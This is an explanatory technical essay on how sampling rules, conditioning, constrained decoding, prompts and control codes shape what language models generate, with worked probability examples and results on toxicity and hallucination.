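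Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the sharpened distribution to find out what it would itself produce. The post-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B then scored 78.4%, up from 75.4% at low temperature. The base version began producing texts that were much too short, the same fault that wide beam search had revealed in GPT-2. The approximate samplers avoid this fault only because they do not reach the sharpened distribution.

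In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran Karan and Du's sampler on three other base models. It raised accuracy on MATH500 by 2.35 to 3.5 percentage points, much less than in the original results, partly because the ordinary sampling it was compared with already used a temperature of 0.6. It gave no consistent gain on the harder problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It also raised the share of AIME responses that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

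Sharpening can make a wrong answer more likely than the correct one, even if the correct answer was more likely before. Suppose three different solutions with a probability of 0.2 each lead to the correct answer, while one solution with a probability of 0.3 leads to a wrong answer. The correct answer then has a total probability of 0.6, against 0.3 for the wrong one. Raising each solution's probability to the fourth power gives the correct answer a weight of 3 × 0.0016 = 0.0048 and the wrong one 0.0081. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) describe this effect in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*. When they took the most common answer among several samples, sharpening lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and test, by up to 18.5 percentage points.

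Yang and colleagues also point out that the same power can sharpen some problems much more than others. At α = 4, a gap of 1 nat between two solutions multiplies the odds between them by e³, or about 20, while a gap of 10 nats multiplies them by e³⁰, or about 10¹³. Some problems therefore barely change, while others are reduced to a single solution. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) proposes adding up the probabilities of all solutions that reach the same answer and sharpening the totals. In the example, this would raise the odds of the correct answer from 2:1 to 16:1. The method requires a definite final answer, which a story does not have.

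### What the settings control

All these rules use only the model's probabilities. Temperature preserves the ranking of the next tokens. Top-k and nucleus sampling preserve the odds between the tokens they keep. Whole-text sharpening preserves the ranking of complete texts, and two texts with the same probability stay equally probable, whatever their subject or tone. The settings therefore control how far samples spread around what is already likely under the model, but no value of T or k specifies a cheerful tone, a text about whales or a true statement.

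Changing a setting can still shift what the texts are about, as a side effect. Suppose the ten texts starting with A praise a film and the one starting with B pans it, and the model normally writes the bad review 40% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces this to 31%, while squaring the probabilities of whole texts raises it to 82%. The results differ because the model has ten ways of praising the film and only one of panning it, not because of any judgement about the film. A user can neither see nor choose how many ways there are.

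## Why realistic sampling gives little control over the kind of text

Someone who asks for a cheerful text, or for one about whales, would accept any member of a very large set. The wanted property is an attribute, written a, and the set of all texts that have it is a region. The probability that a sample falls in the region is the sum of the model's probabilities for the texts in it:

p(a) = Σ p(x), with x running over the region.

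When an attribute is a matter of degree, a classifier or a word list can serve as an attribute model, which estimates the probability p(a | x) that a text x has the attribute. The sum over all texts becomes p(a) = Σ p(a | x) p(x).

Ancestral sampling produces each kind of text in proportion to its probability under the model. A model that imitated its training documents perfectly would therefore produce cheerful texts exactly as often as they occur in those documents. Better imitation moves the share of cheerful texts toward that frequency, regardless of what the user wants.

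### Sampling until the right text appears

The simplest way to get a text with attribute a is rejection sampling, which means drawing samples until one has the attribute. If each sample has it with probability p(a), the average number of draws N satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p(a)) N, because the first draw always happens and the search starts again if it fails. Therefore N = 1/p(a).

In an early steering experiment, 11% of unsteered GPT-2 texts matched a chosen topic. At that rate, a user needs nine draws on average to get a match, and 26 to be 95% sure of getting one, because the chance that n draws all fail is (1 − p(a))ⁿ, where p(a) is the share of samples with attribute a. If three independent attributes each appear in 10% of samples, only one text in a thousand has all three, so the user needs 1,000 draws on average and about 3,000 for 95% certainty. Real attributes are seldom independent.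 Cheerful obituaries, for example, are probably rarer than they would be if tone and genre were independent.

Rejection sampling takes a lot of compute, but the texts it returns follow the model's distribution within the region exactly, because it discards texts outside the region and leaves the relative odds of the others unchanged.

Models produce some broad subjects much more often than others. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) gave several families of models minimal inputs with no topic. GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, produced programming content 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6% of the time. Llama's most frequent category was literary content, at 9.1%, so a user would need about 11 samples on average to get one literary text. DeepSeek models often wrote religious text, and Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice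 questions.

These shares reflect both the training documents and any post-training. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reports that text generated without a real prompt was closer to the training data than continuations of 1,000-token passages, which fits the idea that unprompted output mirrors the training data. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), researchers sampled 50 completions for each of eight vague prompts from a base model and its post-trained version. The post-trained version concentrated on fewer topics for every prompt. As a result, it takes fewer samples to get its most common topics but more to get most others.

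### Known beginnings and wanted endings

To sample a text that begins with a given sentence, a program doesn't have to wait for the model to produce that sentence by chance. It can put the sentence in the prefix and let the model continue. The result follows the correct conditional distribution, even if the model would have produced that opening only once in a billion texts. Prompts give partial control because they set the beginning of the text in this way.

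*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) uses the example of a text that has to end in the word "love". Computing the probability of this ending directly would require adding up the probabilities of all sequences that have it. About 2 × 10⁸⁹ sequences of 20 GPT-2 tokens have "love" as the last token.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) makes the same distinction for other conditions. As it writes, a program can enforce any requirement that depends only on a limited opening. An exact length, a fixed number of syllables or a prescribed last line also depends on text not yet written. So does filling a gap in the middle of a document, since the new passage has to lead into what follows. Tone and topic are also properties of the whole text, though an opening can make them more or less likely.

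### Bayes' rule for attributes

What the user wants is a sample from p(x | a), the model's distribution restricted to texts with the attribute. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, point out that generative models learn only p(x). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x | a) = p(a | x) p(x) / p(a).

The language model supplies p(x) and the attribute model supplies p(a | x). Since p(a) is the same for every text, p(x | a) is proportional to p(a | x) p(x), so it is easy to compare two finished texts. Suppose text A has a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ under the language model and a 90% chance of counting as cheerful, while text B has a probability of 10⁻⁵⁹ and a 5% chance. Under the language model alone, B is ten times as probable as A, but given that the text is cheerful, A is 1.8 times as probable as B.

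To write a text, however, a program has to choose one token at a time. Bayes' rule also applies to a single step:

p(xₜ | earlier, a) = p(xₜ | earlier) · p(a | up to t) / p(a | earlier).

Here "earlier" stands for the tokens before xₜ, and "up to t" for those tokens plus xₜ. The first factor is the model's ordinary output. The ratio measures how much the new token raises or lowers the chance that the finished text will have the attribute. In the product of these ratios over a whole text, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving p(a | x) / p(a). Sampling with the corrected probabilities therefore gives exactly p(x | a). *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives this rule and notes that it is an instance of the Doob h-transform, a standard construction in probability theory.

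The difficulty is in the numerator:

p(a | up to t) = Σ p(rest | up to t) p(a | whole text),

where the sum runs over every possible ending. A classifier that judges finished texts does not provide this number, which is an average of its judgements over all the ways the model might go on. Whole-text sharpening runs into a sum over endings of the same kind.

Suppose a model starts a text with "The" with probability 0.7 and "My" with probability 0.3, and the text has to end in "love". Of the texts that start with "The", 1% end that way, compared with 20% of those that start with "My". The total probability of the attribute is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067. The corrected probabilities of the two openings are

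- "The": 0.007 / 0.067 = 0.10
- "My": 0.060 / 0.067 = 0.90

Rejection sampling would produce the same proportions but take about 15 draws per text. To produce them without rejecting draws, the program must have the 1% and 20% figures before it writes the second word.

### Blocking violations as they arise

A common shortcut is to forbid a token only when it would break the rule, and to rescale the remaining probabilities. Neither "The" nor "My" rules out an ending in "love", so this method keeps their original probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. It changes the probabilities only at the last word, which must be "love" regardless of what came before. Seven in ten of its texts start with "The", but only one in ten should, and many of them will read like "The council will repair the bridge in love".

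Software often uses this method to guarantee output in a strict format, such as valid program code. According to *AdapTrack* (2025), a correct method should instead preserve the model's relative probabilities for any two valid texts.

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives a small example of the error. A model writes three binary digits at random, and a rule requires exactly one of them to be 1. The valid texts 001, 010 and 100 are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/3. Blocking instead gives them probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The first digit is still 1 half the time, and the other two digits must then be 0, so 100 gets a probability of 1/2.

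The general formula explains the pattern. If mₜ is the total probability of the tokens that the rule still allows at step t, blocking produces a text x with probability

q(x) = p(x) / (m₁ · m₂ · … · mₙ),

while the correct value is p(x) / p(a). The text 100 passes through two steps at which the rule removes half of the probability, so its probability rises from 1/8 to 1/2. Blocking thus favours texts that had many chances to break the rule, since each narrow escape multiplies their probability.

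The distortion can grow quickly with length. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) uses a rule that allows only five-digit binary strings starting with 1 and the string 00000. If the model makes all 17 valid strings equally likely, each should have a probability of 1/17, but blocking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2. With 20-digit strings under the same kind of rule, the string of zeros would still get 1/2, though its correct probability would be about 1 in 524,000.

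Researchers can approximate the missing term. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) describes a method that uses a hidden Markov model in place of the language model to estimate whether a valid ending is still likely. A hidden Markov model is a much simpler model of text, for which a computer can calculate the sum over endings. Its estimates apply to the language model only to the extent that the two models agree, and the method does not guarantee convergence to the correct distribution. *GrammarRL* (September 2026) still describes exact conditioning as generally impractical for autoregressive generation.

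### How hard exact conditioning is

For some attributes, no model of this type can supply the missing term efficiently, according to *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021). The proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed setting is fast, but in the worst case every known method of finding one that works takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

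The distribution in the proof can be read as a case of conditioning. The language model is a trivial one that writes 0, 1 or the end of the text with probability 1/3 each, so a text of n digits has probability (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹. The attribute is that the text consists of a formula, encoded in digits, followed by values for its variables that make the formula true, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Both factors in Bayes' rule are easy to compute for a finished text.

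For any formula F, we can build a new formula, "the first variable is false, or F holds for the other variables". The new formula always has a solution, because making the first variable false is enough. It has a solution that starts with "true" only if F has a solution. So if the new formula is the prefix, the correct probability that the next digit is 1 is above zero exactly when F has a solution. A model that gave the right next-token probabilities would solve any satisfiability problem in one step.

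Lin and colleagues assume that the computation for each token and the number of parameters grow at most polynomially with the length of the text, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it. They also assume that NP is not contained in P/poly. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. P/poly is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time given a polynomial-sized set of hints for each input length. Trained parameters act as such hints. Nobody has proved the second assumption, which is stronger than the better-known P ≠ NP, but most computer scientists believe it.

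Given these assumptions, more training data or computation cannot help. Even approximation to within a constant factor is impossible in general, including when every text has nonzero probability, as it does with softmax. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) reaches a similar result assuming only P ≠ NP, for models whose parameters do not grow with the text. It shows that for some efficient autoregressive model and some efficiently checkable attribute, no efficient autoregressive model can produce exactly the permitted texts.

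Pachet and Roy show that even the probability of a given text length can be hard to calculate exactly. They construct a model that writes m random binary digits, then stops if the digits solve a given formula and otherwise adds one more symbol before stopping. The probability that the text has length m is the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. Calculating it exactly therefore amounts to counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any.

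All three results concern worst cases, and the examples are artificial. They don't show that cheerfulness is hard to condition on, and Lin and colleagues leave open whether most efficiently checkable attributes have the problem. Rejection sampling is exact and takes 1/p(a) draws, so the hard cases must involve regions that are very rare given the prefix. Pachet and Roy suggest that their results explain why language models often miss a metre by one syllable. These misses are weak evidence for that explanation, because they could also occur because models read and write tokens, which don't directly record syllables.

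Lin and colleagues describe models that avoid this limit but have other drawbacks. An energy-based model assigns a score to each whole text, so it can multiply p(x) by any p(a | x), but it cannot sample efficiently. A latent-variable model writes hidden text before the visible text, but it cannot efficiently compute a text's probability. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) also notes that intermediate reasoning steps extend what autoregressive transformers can compute. A model that picks the values first can easily write a formula that they satisfy, but picking values first does not help when someone else supplies the formula.

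### Toxic text

Most users want to avoid insults, and researchers have measured how often models produce them without a prompt. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) generated 10,000 texts from each of five models, giving the models only the marker that opens a document. They limited each text to 20 tokens and used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9. They scored the texts with Perspective API, a commercial classifier, and counted a text as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

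With the smallest GPT-2, the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 samples was 0.33. If r is the probability that a single sample is toxic, then 1 − (1 − r)²⁵ = 0.33, so r is about 1.6%. A user with a reliable classifier could reject the toxic texts and would need only 1.02 samples on average per acceptable text. Without a filter, a service that generated a million such texts a day would produce around 16,000 toxic ones.

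The rates of toxic text seemed to depend on the training text. GPT-1, which learned from books, became toxic in fewer samples than GPT-2, and a model set to write in the style of Wikipedia had lower toxicity scores than the others. Gehman and colleagues found a significant amount of offensive content in WebText, GPT-2's training data. When GPT-2 continued openings that the classifier had scored as non-toxic, the probability of at least one toxic text in 25 was still 0.48. These openings were first halves of sentences from the web, and many came from sentences that were toxic as a whole, so the figure may be higher than for ordinary text.

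A local rule that sets the probability of every word on a list of slurs and swear words to zero lowered the unprompted figure from 0.33 to 0.27, or from about 1.6% to 1.3% per sample. The rule blocks the listed words but not insults made of ordinary words.

These measurements define the region as whatever the classifier marks as toxic. In a check on 100 GPT-2 texts, three of the researchers agreed with Perspective only about 80% of the time. Earlier studies had found that such classifiers overestimate toxicity in text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English. Even a low error rate matters when an attribute is rare. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, those texts would make up more than half of the 1.6% marked as toxic.

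More recent measurements use prompts chosen to provoke toxic output, so they don't provide a newer estimate of the unprompted rate. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) reports results for 1,199 of the most difficult prompts from Gehman and colleagues' collection, at a temperature of 0.1. Without any intervention, the toxic rate was 63.9% for the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, 58.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and 29.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The models differ in training data, size and later training, so it is unclear from these figures why their rates differ.

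Models can still produce toxic text after post-training. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026), four post-trained models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families gave toxic responses to between 33.7% and 39.5% of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of subtler hostile statements. This was meant as a stress test, so the rates in normal use are presumably much lower.

*TriEval* (2026) criticises the reliance on Perspective because the service can change between versions. According to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, it will shut down after December 31, 2026. Nobody will then be able to score new models in the same way, which will make them harder to compare with older ones.

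### False statements

GPT-2 writes insults partly because its training documents contain them. A language model can also write false statements even if none appear in its training documents. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, prove this for arbitrary facts, which no rule can predict, such as that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. In their idealised setting, each training document states at most one such fact, every stated fact is true, and the model writes without a prompt.

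New documents will sometimes state facts that are missing from the training data, and a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates how often. If we remove a random document from the training data, its fact is missing from the rest only if that fact occurred exactly once. The share of documents whose fact occurs only once is therefore a good estimate of how often a new document will state an unseen fact.

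If that share is 20%, a model whose probabilities match human writing has to put about 20% of its probability on statements outside its training data. The data doesn't show which of those statements are true. For a person whose birthday is missing, one date is right and 364 are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods. Cross-entropy training favours this outcome because a model that gave no probability to unseen birthdays would have an infinite loss on the first new one, while spreading probability evenly over 365 dates gives a loss of only 5.9 nats.

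The matching condition is calibration. In Kalai and Vempala's sense, a model is calibrated if the statements it generates with probability about z appear, on average, in a share z of human-written text. With at least 99% probability over the choice of n training documents, their simplest bound is

falsehood rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

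The bound applies only to arbitrary facts. Kalai and Vempala give the hypothetical example that half of all posts about people's lunches state a fact that occurs nowhere else. A calibrated model would then invent the facts in about half of the lunch posts it generates. References to published articles usually occur many times, and arithmetic follows rules, so there is no statistical reason for a model to get either wrong. The theory therefore does not explain invented references, one of the best-known failures of language models. Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

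Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive the result from a more general one about classification. Imagine a test in which half of the texts are valid documents and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to tell them apart. A language model can act as the classifier by accepting any text whose probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They prove that

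rate of generated errors ≥ 2 · (classification error) − |V| / |E| − δ,

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the shares of generated and real texts that the classifier accepts. A model that cannot recognise errors of some kind must then also generate them. This covers more than missing facts. A model that sees only the two preceding words, for example, cannot tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "his mind" or "her mind", so it gets at least half of such cases wrong.

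Their version for arbitrary facts also includes prompts and the answer "I don't know". If s is the share of training examples whose question is answered exactly once, then with at least 99% probability the error rate is at least

s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, with s = 0.2 and 364 wrong dates, the bound is 0.18 for 100 million examples and 0.08 for one million, less δ in each case. Their summary, that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, holds only when the corrections are negligible.

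They argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts that the classifier accepts, multiplying their probabilities by a factor slightly above one, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one, would lower the loss. When the factor is one, the slope of the loss with respect to it has magnitude δ, so training has not reached a minimum until δ is near zero.

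Real base models may not be calibrated in this sense. Both papers reprint a chart that shows GPT-4 well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, but the chart covers multiple-choice questions, and Kalai and Vempala note that this differs from the calibration they study. Braverman and colleagues found that entropy rises in long generations, which also suggests that base models give lower probabilities to their own texts than to human ones. This could make δ large, which would weaken the bound without making the models more truthful.

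*Innovation* (2026) examines another assumption. The short form of Kalai and Vempala's bound requires that no unseen statement be much more probable than the average one. Without this condition, the correction for the number of possible falsehoods grows in proportion to the size of the training collection, until the bound no longer rules anything out. Real facts may well violate the condition, since some unseen statements are far more likely to come up than others.

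Both papers reject the belief that falsehoods are unavoidable, though the title of the 2023 paper has encouraged it. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a fixed database of answers and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It never produces a falsehood, but it imitates human text very poorly. A model that matched p* exactly would also make no errors if the documents contained none, but learning p* exactly would take an unrealistic amount of data.

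After pretraining, developers can reduce a model's false statements by accepting worse calibration. Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this, because nine of the ten they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing has a higher expected score than declining to answer. When they asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

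Rejection sampling does not solve the problem for arbitrary facts, because it needs an attribute model for truth. A classifier trained on the same documents would have no information about a birthday that none of them mentions. That information has to come from outside the text distribution, such as from a database that the program queries while generating text.

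## What a prompt can and cannot control

Users have some control over the output because they choose the prefix. Someone who wants a recipe can type the title of one, and the model will probably continue with a list of ingredients.

How much control this gives depends on what usually follows the opening. A base model continues a prompt as it would continue any other text. The prompt therefore works as evidence about what kind of document this is, and not as an order. Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. For a prompt u and an attribute a,

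p(a | u) / p(not a | u) = [p(u | a) / p(u | not a)] · [p(a) / p(not a)],

where p(u | a) is the share of texts with the attribute that begin with u, and p(u | not a) is the same share among all other texts. Suppose 11% of unprompted texts are about the topic a user wants. An opening that is ten times as common in texts on that topic as in other texts raises the share to 55%, and one that is a hundred times as common raises it to 93%. An opening that is equally common in both leaves the share at 11%, however clearly it states what the user wants.

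A person would read "Write a cheerful story about a whale" as an instruction, but a base model may continue it with another exercise, as on a school worksheet. The model is likely to write a cheerful story if the prompt is instead the title "The Whale Who Loved Mondays: A Bedtime Story", even though the title contains no request.

### Hints and examples with GPT-2

WebText contains many passages that happen to demonstrate a task. For example, Radford and colleagues found sentences in which a writer quotes a French saying and then explains it in English. A model needs some ability to translate to predict such passages well, and the researchers expected that a suitable prompt would get the model to use this ability.

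They tested the idea on summaries of news articles. After each article they added "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", which internet users often write before a brief summary. GPT-2 then generated 100 tokens with top-k sampling at k = 2, and the first three sentences counted as the summary. ROUGE scores measure how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. The averages of three such scores were:

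| Summary | Average ROUGE |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 without the hint | 15.03 |
| Three random sentences from the article | 20.98 |
| GPT-2 with "TL;DR:" | 21.40 |
| First three sentences of the article | 31.55 |
| Best system trained for the task | 32.75 |

The hint clearly changed what GPT-2 wrote, but its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. The summaries often focused on the end of the article or got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash.

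To test translation, Radford and colleagues gave GPT-2 a prompt containing pairs of the form "English sentence = French sentence", followed by a new English sentence and an equals sign. GPT-2 scored 5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100, which is slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French into English it scored 11.5, while the best system that had learned without translated examples scored 33.5. WebText had only about 10 megabytes of French in its 40 gigabytes, because they had tried to remove non-English pages. The examples in the prompt could indicate that French should come next, but they could not make up for how little French GPT-2 had learned.

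Example questions and answers in the prompt helped GPT-2 give short answers to factual questions, but only 4.1% of those answers were correct.

OpenAI called GPT-2 "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it continues, but also said that getting a good sample took a few tries. On topics common in the training data, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*, about half of the samples were reasonable, while on highly technical subjects the model could do poorly. When half of the samples are reasonable, a user needs two tries on average to get a reasonable one, and five to be 97% sure of getting one. "Reasonable" was OpenAI's informal judgement, and a reasonable sample about Brexit might still lack the tone or opinion the user wanted.

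### Openings that work against the user

A prompt can set the topic of a text while making the tone the user wants less likely. Uber's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) uses the prefix "The food is awful", which the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 continued with complaints about rude, lazy staff and disgusting food. This is good imitation, because few people who begin a review this way go on to praise the restaurant. But it doesn't help a user who wants the text to turn positive after this opening.

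The user could add "but the music" to the opening, which would make praise much more likely. But the user has then written the turn to praise, and may have to step in again if the text drifts back to complaints. The user also can't change some openings, such as a customer's letter that a program has to continue.

Another option is to put the name of the attribute before the unchanged opening. Yu, Yu and Sagae (2021) tried this in *Attribute Alignment* with the same version of GPT-2. They placed the word "positive" or "negative" before 15 neutral openings such as "Once upon a time", and used a classifier trained on film reviews to estimate how likely each text was to have the requested sentiment. The average estimate was 49.24% without the extra word and 52.24% with it. The perplexity of the texts under a larger GPT-2 rose from 37.78 to 57.50.

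The formula for the odds explains why the label had so little effect. Hardly any document begins "positive Once upon a time", and the few that do are no more likely to be cheerful than the rest. Yu and colleagues add that the label may disturb the patterns GPT-2 has learned, because ordinary sentences don't start this way. The perplexity covers the opening as well as the continuation, so the unusual first word may account for part of the rise. Yu and colleagues tested only bare labels. An opening that reads like part of a real document, such as the heading of a five-star review, would probably have worked better.

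### Labels built in during training

A label would be strong evidence if the training documents had carried it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on this principle. They placed a control code at the start of every training sequence to mark its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a particular forum on Reddit. The model therefore learned

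p(x | c) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, c),

where c is the code. Training still minimised the loss on the next token, but the code was now part of the context for every prediction. When a user supplies the code for horror stories, the model samples from its distribution for horror stories from the first word on. With the same opening, "A knife", the horror code led to a stabbing and a weeping spider, while the code for reviews led to a satisfied customer with a four-star rating.

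Codes can be combined. To get a one-star or five-star review, the user can add the rating after the code for the source. Keskar and colleagues also put each web page's address in front of its text, which let users prompt the model with invented addresses. One invented CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister produced a story about Barack Obama and David Cameron when its date was in 2014, and about Donald Trump and Theresa May when its date was in 2018. The address controlled the story's period but did not make the story accurate. With a date in September 2007, the story had George W. Bush meeting Tony Blair, who had left office that June.

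The drawback of this design is that developers must choose the codes before training the model. Salesforce's *Introducing a conditional transformer language model for controllable generation* reports over 50 codes, and Yu and colleagues count 55. When Dathathri and colleagues wanted to compare CTRL with their own method on seven topics, they found no matching code for military or space. Adding a code means retraining the model, and the original training took about two weeks on 256 cores of Google's specialised chips.

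A code also brings in everything else its documents have in common. CTRL had no code for a positive tone, so Dathathri and colleagues used the code for highly rated reviews. One of their openings was "The lake", which the model had to continue as if it began a glowing product review. This method can produce a positive tone, but it also brings in the subject matter and style of online shopping.

Keskar and colleagues also used the codes to estimate the likely source of a text. By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) p(c), and they gave every source the same prior probability p(c). For the sentence "Global warming is a lie." the most likely source was a forum for unpopular opinions, followed by one for conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, the most likely source was a forum that explains difficult subjects in simple terms, followed by one about science. An ordinary base model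 has no codes and has to infer the kind of document from the prompt. If it is similarly sensitive to punctuation, a single mark can change the kind of text it produces.

### Few-shot prompting

In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and then a new case for the model to complete. This needs no special training and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and a user can write such a prompt for any task. Radford and colleagues used such prompts for translation with GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, made the method widely known, and with GPT-3 it became a general way to use a language model.

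Several examples in a prompt work better than one because their evidence multiplies. Suppose one document in 100,000 is a list of English sentences with French translations, and each translated pair is 20 times as likely in such a list as in any other document. If the pairs are independent evidence, three of them multiply the odds that the document is such a list by 8,000, which raises the chance to only 7%. Five pairs multiply the odds by 3.2 million and raise the chance to 97%.

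Accidental features of the examples count as evidence too. If all five example sentences are about hotels, a sixth about hotels becomes more likely, whether or not the user wants that. Examples also take up context. This was a serious limit with GPT-2, whose context held only 1,024 tokens, and longer prompts still use more memory and computing time.

According to *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (2025), researchers then made prompting more systematic. Some wrote programs that search for effective prompts, and others replaced the prompt's words with vectors they could adjust directly. Developers also trained models on large collections of tasks described in ordinary language, so that a plain request would be enough.

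### Whether a suitable prompt exists

If one prompt fails, another might succeed. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) studies which outputs a prompt can produce, using control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with driving a system into a desired state. Given a fixed text, an output is reachable if putting some prompt of at most k tokens in front of the text makes the model produce that output with greedy decoding.

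They took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia and chose a target for the next token. A program then looked for a prompt that would make the target the model's first choice. For prompts of four or more tokens, it used a method that estimates from the network's internal calculations which replacement tokens would make the target more likely, tests the best candidates, and repeats. With up to ten prompt tokens, the results for Falcon-7b, a model with 7 billion parameters, were:

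| Target token | Share for which the search found a prompt |
|---|---|
| The token that came next in the original text | 97.16% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely tokens | 89.39% |
| A token from anywhere in the ranking, from most to least likely | 46.43% |

In some cases, a prompt of four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely one. Among tokens from the whole ranking for which the search found a working prompt, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. A token's low probability under one prompt is therefore a poor guide to whether the model might write it under another.

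The percentages are lower bounds, because the search may have missed prompts that work. *When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, interprets such results in the same way. Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs of a single attention layer cannot be reached with a prompt of k tokens. The layer's output combines a contribution from the fixed text with one from the prompt. If the fixed text's contribution points away from the target by more than kγ, the prompt cannot cancel it. The number γ depends on the fixed text, the layer's weights and the largest size a token's vector can have. Because the limit is proportional to k, a longer prompt can cancel more. The proof does not extend to a full network with many layers.

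These results do not show that a user could find the prompt. With a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, there are roughly 10⁴⁸ prompts of ten tokens. The search requires access to the model's weights and does not favour prompts that a person could read or would think of. It also requires the exact target, and a user who already knows the next word has little need for a language model. The experiments covered only single-token targets, while a cheerful story consists of hundreds of tokens that the user does not know in advance.

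Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, measured something closer to a user's situation. They estimate which values of an attribute, such as length or formality, a model produces in a dialogue when the inputs come from a chosen collection of prompts. If a value appears with probability p, the chance that m random prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ᵐ. With N possible values, the chance of missing at least one that is this common is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to use

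m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

prompts, provided that m is also at least N. For 20 values, with p and δ both at 5%, this comes to 117 prompts. If a value never appears, one can be 95% confident that it has a probability below 5% with that collection of prompts. A search like that of Bhargava and colleagues might still reach it.

Cheng and colleagues separate three assumptions that people make when they try to control a model. The first is that some input leads from the current text to the wanted result. The second, which they call controllability, is that such an input exists for every starting text. The third, calibration, is that the result follows the value the user asked for. In their tests of language and image models, control was "surprisingly fragile" and varied with the model and the task. The models were seldom controllable even on simple tasks. Controllability is a demanding standard,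 since a model fails it if a value can't be reached from just one starting text. But it fits the problem with "The food is awful", where the difficulty came from the starting text.

### Plain requests and combined requirements

Instruction training changes what a model predicts will follow a request. In a base model's training text, almost anything could follow a request for a cheerful story, but in the examples developers use to train an assistant, a cheerful story follows. A request then works like one of CTRL's codes, except that users can put it in their own words and developers do not have to list every attribute in advance.

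This resolves most of the 2019 complaint for everyday requests about topic, genre or tone, because a user no longer has to guess how a suitable web page would begin. But an instruction does not work equally well with every model, as Jones and Bergen showed with their persona prompt.

Seven years after GPT-2, users of a base model still need to supply text that the wanted answer would naturally follow. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put three solved examples before each question it gave a base model, because base models do not reliably follow an instruction alone.

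Requests become harder to satisfy when the output has to meet several requirements at once. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, gave three open-weight models a description of a grid with walls and asked for a path from a start to a goal. The path also had to be short, long or safe, where safe meant passing few squares next to a wall. A program could check every answer exactly. With only solved examples in the prompt to guide them, the models met the requirements this often:

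| Model family | Short path | Safe path | Long path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 29.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| Phi | 12.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Llama | 26.9% | 2.7% | 3.2% |

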